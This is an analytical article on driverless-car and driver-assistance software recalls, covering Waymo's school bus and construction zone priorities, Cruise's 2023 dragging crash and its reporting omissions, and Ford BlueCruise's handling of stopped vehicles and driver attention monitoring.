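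The software also stopped the car for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. With this method, the software sometimes determined that the waiting car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove the car onward to clear the path while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

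NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the agency's investigation, describes an incident in Atlanta that September. A Waymo car with no safety operator inside approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped at first, then turned right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus, and drove past its entire left side. As students were getting off nearby, the car passed the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus to keep children where the driver can see them.

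NHTSA did not give a cause for the Atlanta incident, and Waymo's filing doesn't mention Atlanta, but the positions of the vehicles fit the mechanism. A car waiting at the front corner of a bus would block the bus if it were about to pull away. The car went around the bus and hit nobody, which is consistent with Waymo's statement that its sensors and collision avoidance worked fully during these passes and that no collisions occurred. That is only partly reassuring, because cars have to wait for school buses in case a child runs out from somewhere a driver or sensor can't see.

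### Was the prediction wrong, or the priority?

One could blame the new prediction method. If children were still getting off, the bus wasn't about to leave, so the software should not have treated the waiting car as an obstruction. On this view, the recall concerns a performance limit, and Waymo should have improved the predictions.

It's unclear from Waymo's NHTSA filing whether those determinations were wrong. Some may have been right, since a car on a narrow street can easily stop where a bus can't get past it. But the car still has to wait until the bus driver pulls in the stop arm. A perfect predictor would have identified the obstruction, and the car would still have driven on too early. So the priority was wrong however good the predictions were. The new method affected how often the wrong priority mattered, and a bad prediction may well have contributed to particular incidents.

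The remedy supports the same conclusion. Waymo wrote that the corrected software no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo didn't mention going back to the old prediction method.

Correcting one priority would not be enough to stop every illegal pass. Waymo's engineers found the priority problem while analysing an increase in the rate at which its cars passed extended stop arms, which suggests that some cars were already doing this before the August release, for other reasons. Waymo may have been addressing those causes too, since the new software included other, unspecified improvements around school buses.

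### Why the wrong priority did no harm at first

The following table uses an illustrative example, not Waymo's code, to show how the same wrong ranking can be harmless in one release and dangerous in the next. It assumes three ranked rules, with the higher-ranked rule applying whenever two conflict.

| | Before the August release | After the August release | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First priority | Don't hit anything | Don't hit anything | Don't hit anything |
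| Second priority | Don't block priority vehicles | Don't block priority vehicles | Stay stopped for a school bus |
| Third priority | Stay stopped for a school bus | Stay stopped for a school bus | Don't block priority vehicles |
| Does the software determine that the waiting car is blocking a bus? | Almost never | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| What the car does | Waits | Usually waits, but drives on when it seems to be blocking a bus | Waits |

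The first two columns have the same priorities. They differ only in whether the software determines that the car is in the way, and this changes the car's behaviour. In the last column, the software still sometimes determines that the car is in the way, but this no longer affects the car's behaviour because the rule about staying stopped ranks higher.

The risk at each school bus is the chance that the software decides the car is blocking a bus, multiplied by the chance that the car then drives on. Under the wrong ranking, the second probability is close to 1 whenever the path is clear. Suppose the old prediction method concluded that the car was blocking a bus in 1 of every 100,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, and the new one did so in 1 of every 100. Over 10,000 encounters, the expected number of illegal departures would rise from 0.1 to 100. These invented figures show how an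 engineer could see a year of good behaviour and wrongly conclude that the priorities were right.

Waymo's wording supports this reading. According to its filing, the features for not impeding priority vehicles "had previously been present", and the behaviour appeared only with the August release.

### What separate tests can miss

Engineers can test a driving system's predictor and planner separately. They can score predictions against what other road users did, then give the planner a set of predictions and check whether it chooses a good path.

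A change like Waymo's could pass both tests. The new predictor might be more accurate on average, perhaps because it better anticipates when a city bus will pull out. The planner's old tests covered only the situations that the old predictor tended to produce, which almost never triggered the bad priority, but their results still seem valid because the planner hasn't changed.

Waymo's filing does not describe its pre-release testing, so it does not show that the company tested only the separate parts. Testing the whole system could also have missed the problem. If a car departs illegally in 1 of every 100 encounters, engineers need about 300 independent encounters for a 95% chance of seeing it once, because the chance of seeing none is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The encounters also have to vary in ways that can trigger the rule, and a simulated bus that always stops on the same wide street may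 never do so.

It takes less work to force the conflict. Engineers can send the planner a message that the car is blocking a bus while the bus's stop arm is out, and see whether the car stays where it is. They don't need to know how often the predictor will produce that message. This test would have exposed the priority in my table's first column, when the real cars were behaving well.

Conflicts between rules are hard to find because someone has to think of the pair first. A system with 14 rules has 91 pairs, which a team could check one by one. With 200 rules there are 19,900 pairs, and some conflicts involve three or more rules.

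### Two routes into a construction zone

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo's June 2026 recall of 3,871 driving systems that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo said the software wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the zone, failed to recognise the zone, or both.

The filing describes two groups of incidents. In six incidents in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had planned. Waymo said the cars did not recognise the signs. Changing the priority of the driving rules would not have helped, because the software cannot apply a rule about staying out of construction zones until it recognises one.

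In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo cited both mechanisms for these events, again joined by "and/or". It did not say how many of the seven cars each mechanism applied to, or what the other hazards were.

The two mechanisms may be hard to separate even with full access to the logs. Suppose the software compares the expected harm of entering a closed lane with that of staying out. The expected harm of entering is q × Z, where q is the probability the software assigns to the lane being a construction zone and Z is the harm of driving into one. The expected harm of staying out is 5, because of another hazard ahead. If Z is 20 and the software is certain the lane is a construction zone, the expected harm of entering is 20 and the car stays out. If the software assigns a probability of only 0.2, the expected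 harm of entering is 4 and the car goes in.

Engineers could keep this car out of the lane by improving recognition until q is above 0.25, or by raising Z above 25 so that construction zones get a higher priority. An observer who saw only the car's path couldn't tell whether q or Z had been too low. Waymo has not published a formula like this one, but any system that weighs uncertain hazards against each other will have the same ambiguity.

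Raising the priority alone would also make the car less likely to enter any lane that slightly resembled a construction zone, even when it needed that lane to avoid a real hazard. So it makes sense that Waymo changed both. According to the filing, the new software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them a more appropriate priority over other hazards.

It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. This seems the most robust of the three changes, because it doesn't require the software to confirm the zone or to have ranked every hazard correctly. If the other two changes fail and the car enters the zone, it will be moving more slowly when it reaches the workers. However, the software still has to detect a possible construction zone, and slowing down on a freeway risks a rear-end collision.

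Waymo also made operational changes to better identify planned construction zones and to let its remote staff do more for a car that has entered one. These changes help mainly in cases like Phoenix, where information about the closure existed before the car arrived.

Under the test in the previous section, the Phoenix events look like a performance limit, unless nobody had required the software to recognise ramp closure signs. The Bay Area events are probably a mix of performance limits and specification failures. Counting the whole recall as one specification failure would therefore be misleading.

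### When the officer disappears from view

Software can also rank the rules correctly but lose track of the instruction that should take priority. In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where police officers or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, "but the officer was then temporarily obstructed". Waymo had finished updating the software before it filed the recall.

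*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes cars that "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals". The recall for this problem apparently covered all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet, including both the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system.

Police sometimes need drivers to ignore the normal rules and follow their instructions, as Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, and that priority isn't controversial. Hogan also asks what happens if the car loses sight of the person directing traffic. In at least one case, this seems to have led to a collision.

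These accounts give the order of events but not what happened inside the software. It may have treated the officer's signal as valid only while the officer was visible. Once the officer was out of view, perhaps behind a passing truck, the traffic light would have become the highest-priority instruction left, and a green light would have sent the car forward. That would be a specification failure by omission, because nobody had specified how long a hand signal stays in force.

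The designers might instead have required the software to remember the officer, and the tracking might have failed, which would be a performance limit. Or the software might have remembered the signal but given it less weight once it could no longer confirm it, which would be a bad priority. An omitted requirement seems the most natural reading of the Claims Journal account, but a single sentence about the collision is weak evidence.

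A human driver who briefly loses sight of a traffic officer normally stays put, assuming the instruction still holds. Software needs some condition that ends the instruction. This is easy for a school bus, because the driver retracts the stop arm and turns off the lights. An officer may wave the car on, but may also walk away without signalling. If a stop signal never expired, the car could block the intersection long after the officer had left. If it expired after ten seconds, a long truck could block the car's view for that long, and the car could drive off while the officer was still stopping traffic.

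### Would a fixed ranking solve the problem?

One proposal, which researchers have developed in some detail, is to rank all the rules in advance, with safety and traffic law above courtesy and progress, so that a lower rule never overrides a higher one.

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed specifying a driverless car's behavior with a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. The driverless-car company nuTonomy used this format for its own vehicles. Each rule assigns a number to a possible course of events, including the car's path and what other road users do. The number measures how badly those events violate the rule, with zero meaning no violation.

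The priority order of the rules determines which outcomes are better. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

In the school bus example, the higher rule could measure how many metres the car drives while it should be stopped, and the lower rule how many seconds it delays the bus. Waiting might score 0 on the higher rule and 15 on the lower, while driving on might score 12 and 0. The car waits, however long the delay, because waiting scores better on the higher rule.

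The usual alternative is to add up weighted penalties, which doesn't give the same guarantee. Suppose passing the stop arm adds a penalty of 100 points and delaying the bus adds 2 points a second. The car will wait for 50 seconds and then drive past the children. A release test with a 30-second bus stop wouldn't reveal this. Waymo's statements about what the software "prioritizes" could describe either kind of system.

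Designers can leave two rules in a rulebook unranked if they have no good reason to put one above the other, but the car then needs some other way to choose when the two conflict. Censi and colleagues also worked out which later changes, such as adding a new rule below all the existing ones, preserve the preferences that a rulebook has already established. A company could then start from traffic law and add local customs below it without accidentally overriding the law.

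*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for controlling a car with ranked rules. The controller first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If none exists, it relaxes the rules one priority level at a time, starting with the least important. The same method can grade a completed drive, which fails if the controller can find another path that violates the rules less, given their ranking.

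With the right ranking, this check would have failed a car that drove past a stop arm, because the car could have waited and waiting was better. But the same car would have passed under the ranking in the first two columns of the table whenever the software determined that the car was blocking a bus. A company has to get the ranking from a source other than the software it is checking, or the check will repeat the software's mistake.

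One way to decide which driving rule should override another is to ask people. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues had annotators compare different ways of driving through 92 traffic scenarios, and tested how well a handwritten rulebook of 14 rules predicted their preferences. The rulebook did reasonably well compared with models trained on the data and was easier to interpret, and its disagreements with the annotators suggested improvements to the rules. But the driving people prefer in a recording isn't necessarily the safest, and 92 scenarios can't include many rare conflicts.

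### A case where strict ranking fails

Suppose a car is driving on a freeway beside a lane coned off for construction. A truck starts to drift into the car's lane. The closed lane is empty for the next 200 metres, and moving into it is the only way to avoid being hit.

If "stay out of construction zones" ranks above "avoid other freeway hazards", the car stays where it is and the truck hits it. Reversing the order lets the car escape the truck, but it also means the car will drive in among road workers to avoid a piece of loose tyre. The second ranking resembles the priority problem Waymo described in its NHTSA filing. Neither order is right in general, because the better choice depends on how serious the hazard is and whether anyone is in the closed lane.

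A defender of strict ranking could reply that the top rule should instead be to minimise the risk of serious collisions, with the rule about construction zones below it. The car would then cross the cones to escape the truck while avoiding the workers.

This handles the truck, but it also lets tiny differences in estimated risk override the lower rules. If the software puts the risk of a serious collision at 0.0011% in the open lane and 0.0010% in the closed one, a strict ranking sends the car through the cones for a difference that is probably noise. The estimated risks of two paths are almost never exactly equal, so the lower rules would hardly ever have any influence.

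When driving rules are strictly ranked, designers can keep a tiny difference in risk from overriding every lower rule by treating small differences as zero. They then have to choose a threshold, which brings back the kind of trade-off that the ranking was supposed to remove. They can also write exceptions, such as allowing the car to enter an empty closed lane to avoid a severe collision. Each exception adds a condition that the software has to detect correctly and someone has to test.

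A fixed ranking is useful mainly because engineers and regulators can read it and argue about it before a car reaches the street. A reviewer would have had a good chance of noticing that courtesy to buses ranked above stopping for them. But a ranking would not have helped the cars that failed to recognise the ramp closure signs in Phoenix. And if Waymo's engineers never specified how long an officer's signal lasts, reordering the rules they did write would not have reliably kept the car at the intersection.

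## Situations the driving rules did not cover

Driving software can also fail because nobody gave it a rule for the situation it encounters. An omission is harder to find in a recall filing than a bad priority, because there is no instruction to point to. Readers have to infer it from what the software perceived, what it assumed and what the car then did. In the cases below, the software lacked a category of object, a prediction for an unusual vehicle, a strong enough response or a standard of caution. Few are pure omissions, and some are partly faults or performance limits.

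### Objects in the roadway

In May 2024, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove into a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 driving systems, such a collision could happen only when four conditions held together:

1. The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the surface cars drive on.
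2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The filing doesn't define the damage score. Presumably the score estimates how much harm hitting an object would cause, so that the car brakes for a concrete block but not for a paper bag. If so, the software detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score, but rated the likely harm as low.

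Poles usually stand behind a kerb, where a road edge on the map keeps the car away from them whatever their score. The alley lacked that protection. Waymo said its map update would ensure that the map met its own specifications near poles, which implies that the old map did not and that faulty map data was part of the failure. The low score was a performance limit if the designers had meant poles to score high, but an omission if they had never considered a pole standing where cars drive. Waymo corrected both the map and the software.

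Waymo's cars also hit gates and chains over two years. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 driving systems. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven such collisions that happened between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency of nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the collisions caused an injury.

Waymo attributed the sixteen collisions to how the software detected the barrier or how it responded, but did not say how many had each cause. A chain is thin and hangs across a road that looks open on both sides of it, so the software might miss the chain, or might detect it and still assume that the road is open. Waymo claimed only that the new release "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions.

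Smoke poses the reverse difficulty because it can look solid when it isn't. In *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, Campbell (2026) reported in July on a recall by Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company. NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how their cars respond in emergencies. A car may stop in front of a fire engine if it treats smoke as a wall, or drive into whatever the smoke hides if it treats smoke as empty air. The word "confused" in the title could describe either mistake, and the cause could be a missing rule or a sensor that couldn't handle smoke.

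### Vehicles that move in unusual ways

A driving system has to predict where other vehicles will be a few seconds from now. It can usually do this well, because most vehicles travel in the direction they are facing.

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a Waymo car hit it from behind. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

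In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 driving systems, Waymo said the software may have wrongly predicted the pickup's motion. The pickup's rearmost wheels were turned, and it wasn't in line behind the truck. Waymo did not say what the software predicted, but a natural guess is that it assumed the pickup would go where its wheels or body pointed and so leave the lane.

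Waymo called the chance of meeting such a combination exceptionally low, and it probably is, but the rarity of a situation does not determine how often cars mishandle it. At least two Waymo cars encountered this pickup, and both hit it. They ran the same software, so they shared the same weakness, and the first collision did not make the second less likely.

In a similar case in March 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi subsidiary, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that April for 300 vehicles, the software detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the car braked too late because the software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear would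 move with it.

As the previous section described, Waymo's software may have dropped a police officer's instruction once the officer was out of view. Cruise's software did keep track of the half of the bus it could no longer see, but it gave that half more weight than the half it could see. It had no rule for what to do when the two conflicted. One possible rule is that the car should slow down if the surface directly ahead is slowing down, whatever the software has inferred about the rest of the vehicle in front.

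### Water that called for a stop

Waymo's flood recall is the clearest case of software detecting a hazard but not responding strongly enough. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo wrote that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". NHTSA's shorter letter on the recall only implied this. The defect affects only higher-speed roads, where the car may slow down without stopping.

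Slowing is a sensible response to a puddle. It's also a tempting compromise when the software can't tell a puddle from a flood, but it can be much worse than stopping. Suppose that driving slowly into deep water does 80 units of harm and stopping short of it does 2. Slowing for a harmless puddle does 1, and stopping for one does 5, because the car behind may not stop in time. If p is the probability that the water is impassable, slowing is the better choice only when

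80p + (1 − p) < 2p + 5(1 − p),

which means when p is below about 5%. I.e. with these invented figures, slowing is right only if the software is at least 95% sure that the car can get through.

The restriction to faster roads may hint at the reason for the defect. Stopping in a lane where traffic moves at 40 mph is dangerous, and Waymo's designers may have given that danger too much weight, or they may never have written a rule for stopping there. The cause field is blank, so it is unclear which happened. The interim remedy doesn't clarify this either, because it restricts where and when the cars drive (a later section examines this type of remedy) without specifying what they should do when they reach the water.

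### The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

Cruise (2024) later released two reports it had commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's conduct. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the Carnegie Mellon engineer Koopman (2024), combines the two reports into a timeline, which the table below condenses. Times are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

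| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car is now doing about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
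| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over. |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a mode that brings the car to a halt. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on. |

Before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was tracking both the woman and the Nissan accurately, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would enter the car's path. According to Exponent, it did not check whether they might collide with each other. It apparently had no response to a crash in the next lane either, since the car held its speed for about a second afterwards and then gently accelerated.

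It's debatable whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that it would have needed to request braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in the lane, so it could have stopped in time only by reacting with no delay. Koopman argues that it had enough time, which is true in theory. His criticism of the car's behavior in the two seconds before she landed is more persuasive, because a pedestrian had just been struck a few feet away and the car had good reason to slow down. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the collision, but accepted that some drivers would have braked when they saw the first collision.

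According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (November 2023), the company had designed its cars to respond to a collision by either staying put or pulling over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

The woman was so close to the car that the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had only her raised leg in view just before impact. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and selected the milder response, which was to move to the outermost lane and stop. The car was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software determined that the car still had to move. The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the woman underneath. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software never classified or tracked them.

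Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. But the map error counts as a fault under the definition used earlier, and misreading the impact was a performance limit. With correct readings the car would have stayed where it was, so the dragging wasn't purely a specification failure.

When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated anything other than a vehicle as if it might be a person. The design still did not require the car to locate that person before driving off. Koopman proposes requiring the car to stay still until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under it.

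Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. The remedy was an update to the collision detection software. Cruise said the car would have remained stationary on October 2 with the update, but did not explain whether the update identifies impacts more accurately or makes the car act more cautiously when it is uncertain about an impact.

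### What Cruise left out of its reports

Cruise's account of the crash left out the seven seconds after its car first stopped, when its own design failed. Without those seconds, the account covered only what another driver had caused.

Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the morning of October 3, before the company briefed NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Cruise's staff planned to rely on a 45-second video to show officials the dragging, rather than describe it. Internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video properly in three of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise's staff were more forthcoming with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies, where the video played without trouble and a full discussion followed. The DMV said that the footage it saw ended at the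 first stop, and that it learned of the later movement from another government agency.

NHTSA had a copy of the full video that same day. But according to its *Consent Order*, Cruise's one-day and ten-day reports both omitted the dragging, although NHTSA asks for post-crash details on the form. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3.

By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The grounds in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* include both the performance of the cars and the misrepresentation of safety information. The fines came later:

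- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, fined Cruise $112,500. That was the maximum, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, as Claims Journal (2024) reported. Cruise had proposed $75,000, and a ruling by the California Public Utilities Commission had asked it to explain why it shouldn't pay more.
- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million in September 2024, along with at least two years of regular reporting on Cruise's operations, software updates and traffic violations.
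- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

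That last admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. The law firm had read many internal documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors, but no regulators.

All three fines punished what Cruise reported, and none of them punished how its car drove.

### How much caution is owed near a school

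Two weeks after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars used appropriate caution around pedestrians. It counted five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries, and noted that the car had tried to avoid the person each time. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025 without answering the question, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

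A year later the same question came up about Waymo. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with no safety operator hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, during drop-off hours. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby.

NHTSA opened an investigation five days later to examine whether the car had exercised appropriate caution in those surroundings, how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at such times, and whether they keep to the posted speed limit. It also planned to examine what the car did after the impact.

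Better detection may not have helped here, because the SUV may have hidden the child until the last moment. In that case the question is how fast the car should have been going. A car travelling at speed v needs a distance of

vt + v²/2a

to stop, where t is its reaction time and a is its rate of braking. Suppose it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If a child steps into its path 10 metres ahead, it can stop in time from about 20 mph. At 5 metres it can be doing no more than about 12 mph, and at 2 metres about 6 mph. (These figures are illustrative and don't reconstruct the Santa Monica crash.)

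To be certain of never hitting a child, a car would have to pass every parked SUV at jogging pace, in case someone stepped out from behind it. If it only kept to the speed limit, it would occasionally hit a child. Careful human drivers choose a speed somewhere in between, but most of them would struggle to state the rule they use.

If the car obeyed the speed limit and braked the moment the child appeared, Waymo could argue that it did everything anyone could expect of it. In that case every component worked, and any failure was in the speed that the designers considered right for a school street at drop-off time. But "appropriate caution" is a vague standard for judging that speed. NHTSA was right to ask about the intended behaviour, because a log showing only that the car did as designed would not show whether the design was cautious enough.

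### Fallbacks for situations nobody foresaw

The situations in these recalls are so particular that fixing one seems to do little about the next, and the list may have no end. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and each arises once in 100 million miles. A fleet would then meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, and fixing ten kinds would prevent only a thousandth of those encounters. Each would sound far-fetched on its own. Koopman notes that Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through an impact like the one on October 2.

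The usual reply is that designers don't have to foresee every situation if the car has a good general response to each type. For example, a rule against driving into anything solid doesn't need separate categories for poles, chains and backward-facing pickups.

The Cruise crash provides some evidence for this. By the time the car braked, its software was no longer reliably identifying the woman as a pedestrian, and it braked because it detected occupied space ahead. Later, her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip. The software registered this as a loss of driving capability and stopped the car, without detecting a person underneath. Without that stop, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Both responses came too late to prevent serious injury, but neither required anyone to have anticipated this crash.

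The pullover was a general response too, and it made the crash worse. Such a manoeuvre aims to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that this name is too strong, because the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

Every fallback has its own assumptions. Pulling over is safe only if the way to the kerb is clear and nobody is under the car. Stopping in the lane is safe only if the traffic behind can stop too, and if the car isn't on a railway crossing or blocking an ambulance. Asking a remote operator for help requires a working connection and a few seconds to spare. These assumptions are hard for the car to check, because it often needs a fallback when its perception of its surroundings is unreliable. Cruise's software chose to pull over using sensor data from a moment when the woman was too close for the lidar to detect her properly.

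Even braking can be the wrong fallback. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), filed that August, covers 1,194 vehicles that could brake unexpectedly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes the danger as a rear-end collision with someone following closely, and lists a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead as one trigger.

So a good fallback can replace a very long list of situations with a shorter list of those where the fallback is dangerous. That is still a large improvement, as long as somebody works through the shorter list.

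Staying still seems the better default for a car that has just hit something. Waiting holds up traffic and is occasionally hazardous, but a remote operator can end the wait at any time, while an injury caused by moving can't be undone. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded Cruise cars had pushed the designers toward clearing the lane quickly. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the hood, but by then the car was already pulling over. If the car had been designed to wait even ten seconds, the staff could probably have kept it from moving.

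## Designs that depend on an attentive driver

Cruise's remote staff were too far away to stop the car in time. Driver-assistance systems have a human fallback in the driver's seat, but their specification is complete only if that person watches the road and intervenes when necessary. Otherwise, the car can drive into a stopped vehicle even if every part of it works as designed.

Foreseeable misuse doesn't rule out a defect, even if a manufacturer could call it the driver's fault. A company that can predict that many drivers will stop watching the road therefore has to design for them too. It can check their attention, warn them, or limit where and how fast the feature works.

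### Stopped cars at highway speed

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Its adaptive cruise control slows the car behind slower traffic, but Ford designed it not to respond to stationary objects at high speed. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which opened an engineering analysis of an estimated 129,222 Mustang Mach-E SUVs, gives the cutoff as 62 mph. The cutoff is 65 mph in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but cannot order recalls.

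Ford set the cutoff to avoid false alarms. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and sudden braking on a freeway endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could still respond, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary vehicle reliably enough to brake for it at high speed and at night. Hands-free mode works up to 80 mph, so at the top of its speed range only the driver could be relied on to brake for a stopped car. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but didn't mention the cutoff.

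On February 24, 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda at 74.7 mph, killing its driver. The Honda had stopped in the center lane of a San Antonio freeway. Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph and killed their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered before impact. Moments before each crash, a driver just ahead of the Mach-E had swerved around the stopped vehicles, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier.

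Ford pointed out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as KVIA reported. That is consistent with a specification failure, because Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond, so it would have driven on even if every component had worked. The emergency braking, by contrast, had a performance limit, since Ford wanted it to detect stopped vehicles and it couldn't do so reliably.

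NHTSA also reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 non-crash reports involving BlueCruise and similar Ford systems. Drivers often wrote that they had expected the car to slow for a stopped or slow-moving vehicle and had to brake hard when it didn't. These drivers were attentive enough to avoid a crash, but they didn't know which situations Ford had left to them. After the NTSB published its findings in spring 2026, NHTSA said it had three BlueCruise investigations pending, according to Shepardson.

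### How a car checks for attention

A car can measure a driver's attention only indirectly. A torque sensor in the steering column detects the small forces a driver's hands put on the wheel. A cabin camera tracks the driver's head and eyes. The version of BlueCruise in the two fatal crashes used both, in different combinations.

| | Hands-required mode | Hands-free mode |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | No restriction by road type | Mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps |
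| Maximum cruising speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |
| What the car monitors | Steering torque and gaze | Gaze |
| First warning | After 15 seconds without steering input, or 5 seconds of looking away | After 5 seconds of looking away |

If the driver doesn't respond to the first warning, the car issues stronger ones. But all the warnings depend on the initial measurement, and a driver can pass either sensor's check without watching the road, for example by keeping a hand on the wheel while reading a message. The camera is a better check, but the NTSB found two gaps in how Ford used it.

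One problem was that a brief glance at the road reset the warning timer. A driver could look away for 4.5 seconds, look up for half a second, and repeat this for ten minutes without getting a warning, despite spending 90% of the time looking elsewhere. The Altoona Mirror (2026) reported that the San Antonio driver only glanced briefly at the road while searching for a charging station.

The software also couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object held in the line of sight. The Philadelphia driver appeared to be looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel. She was also impaired by alcohol, which Ford had not designed the camera system to detect. The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars add up short glances over time and recognise when a driver is looking at a phone in the line of sight.

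Even a perfect gaze tracker with a five-second timer can warn too late. At 74.7 mph a car covers about 550 feet in five seconds. If the driver then takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs roughly another 425 feet to stop. So a driver who looks away just as a stopped car comes into view, and looks up only at the warning, needs nearly 1,000 feet. (The reaction time and braking rate are illustrative.)

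### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's largest study of inattentive drivers concerned Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-keeping feature called Autosteer. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in June 2022.

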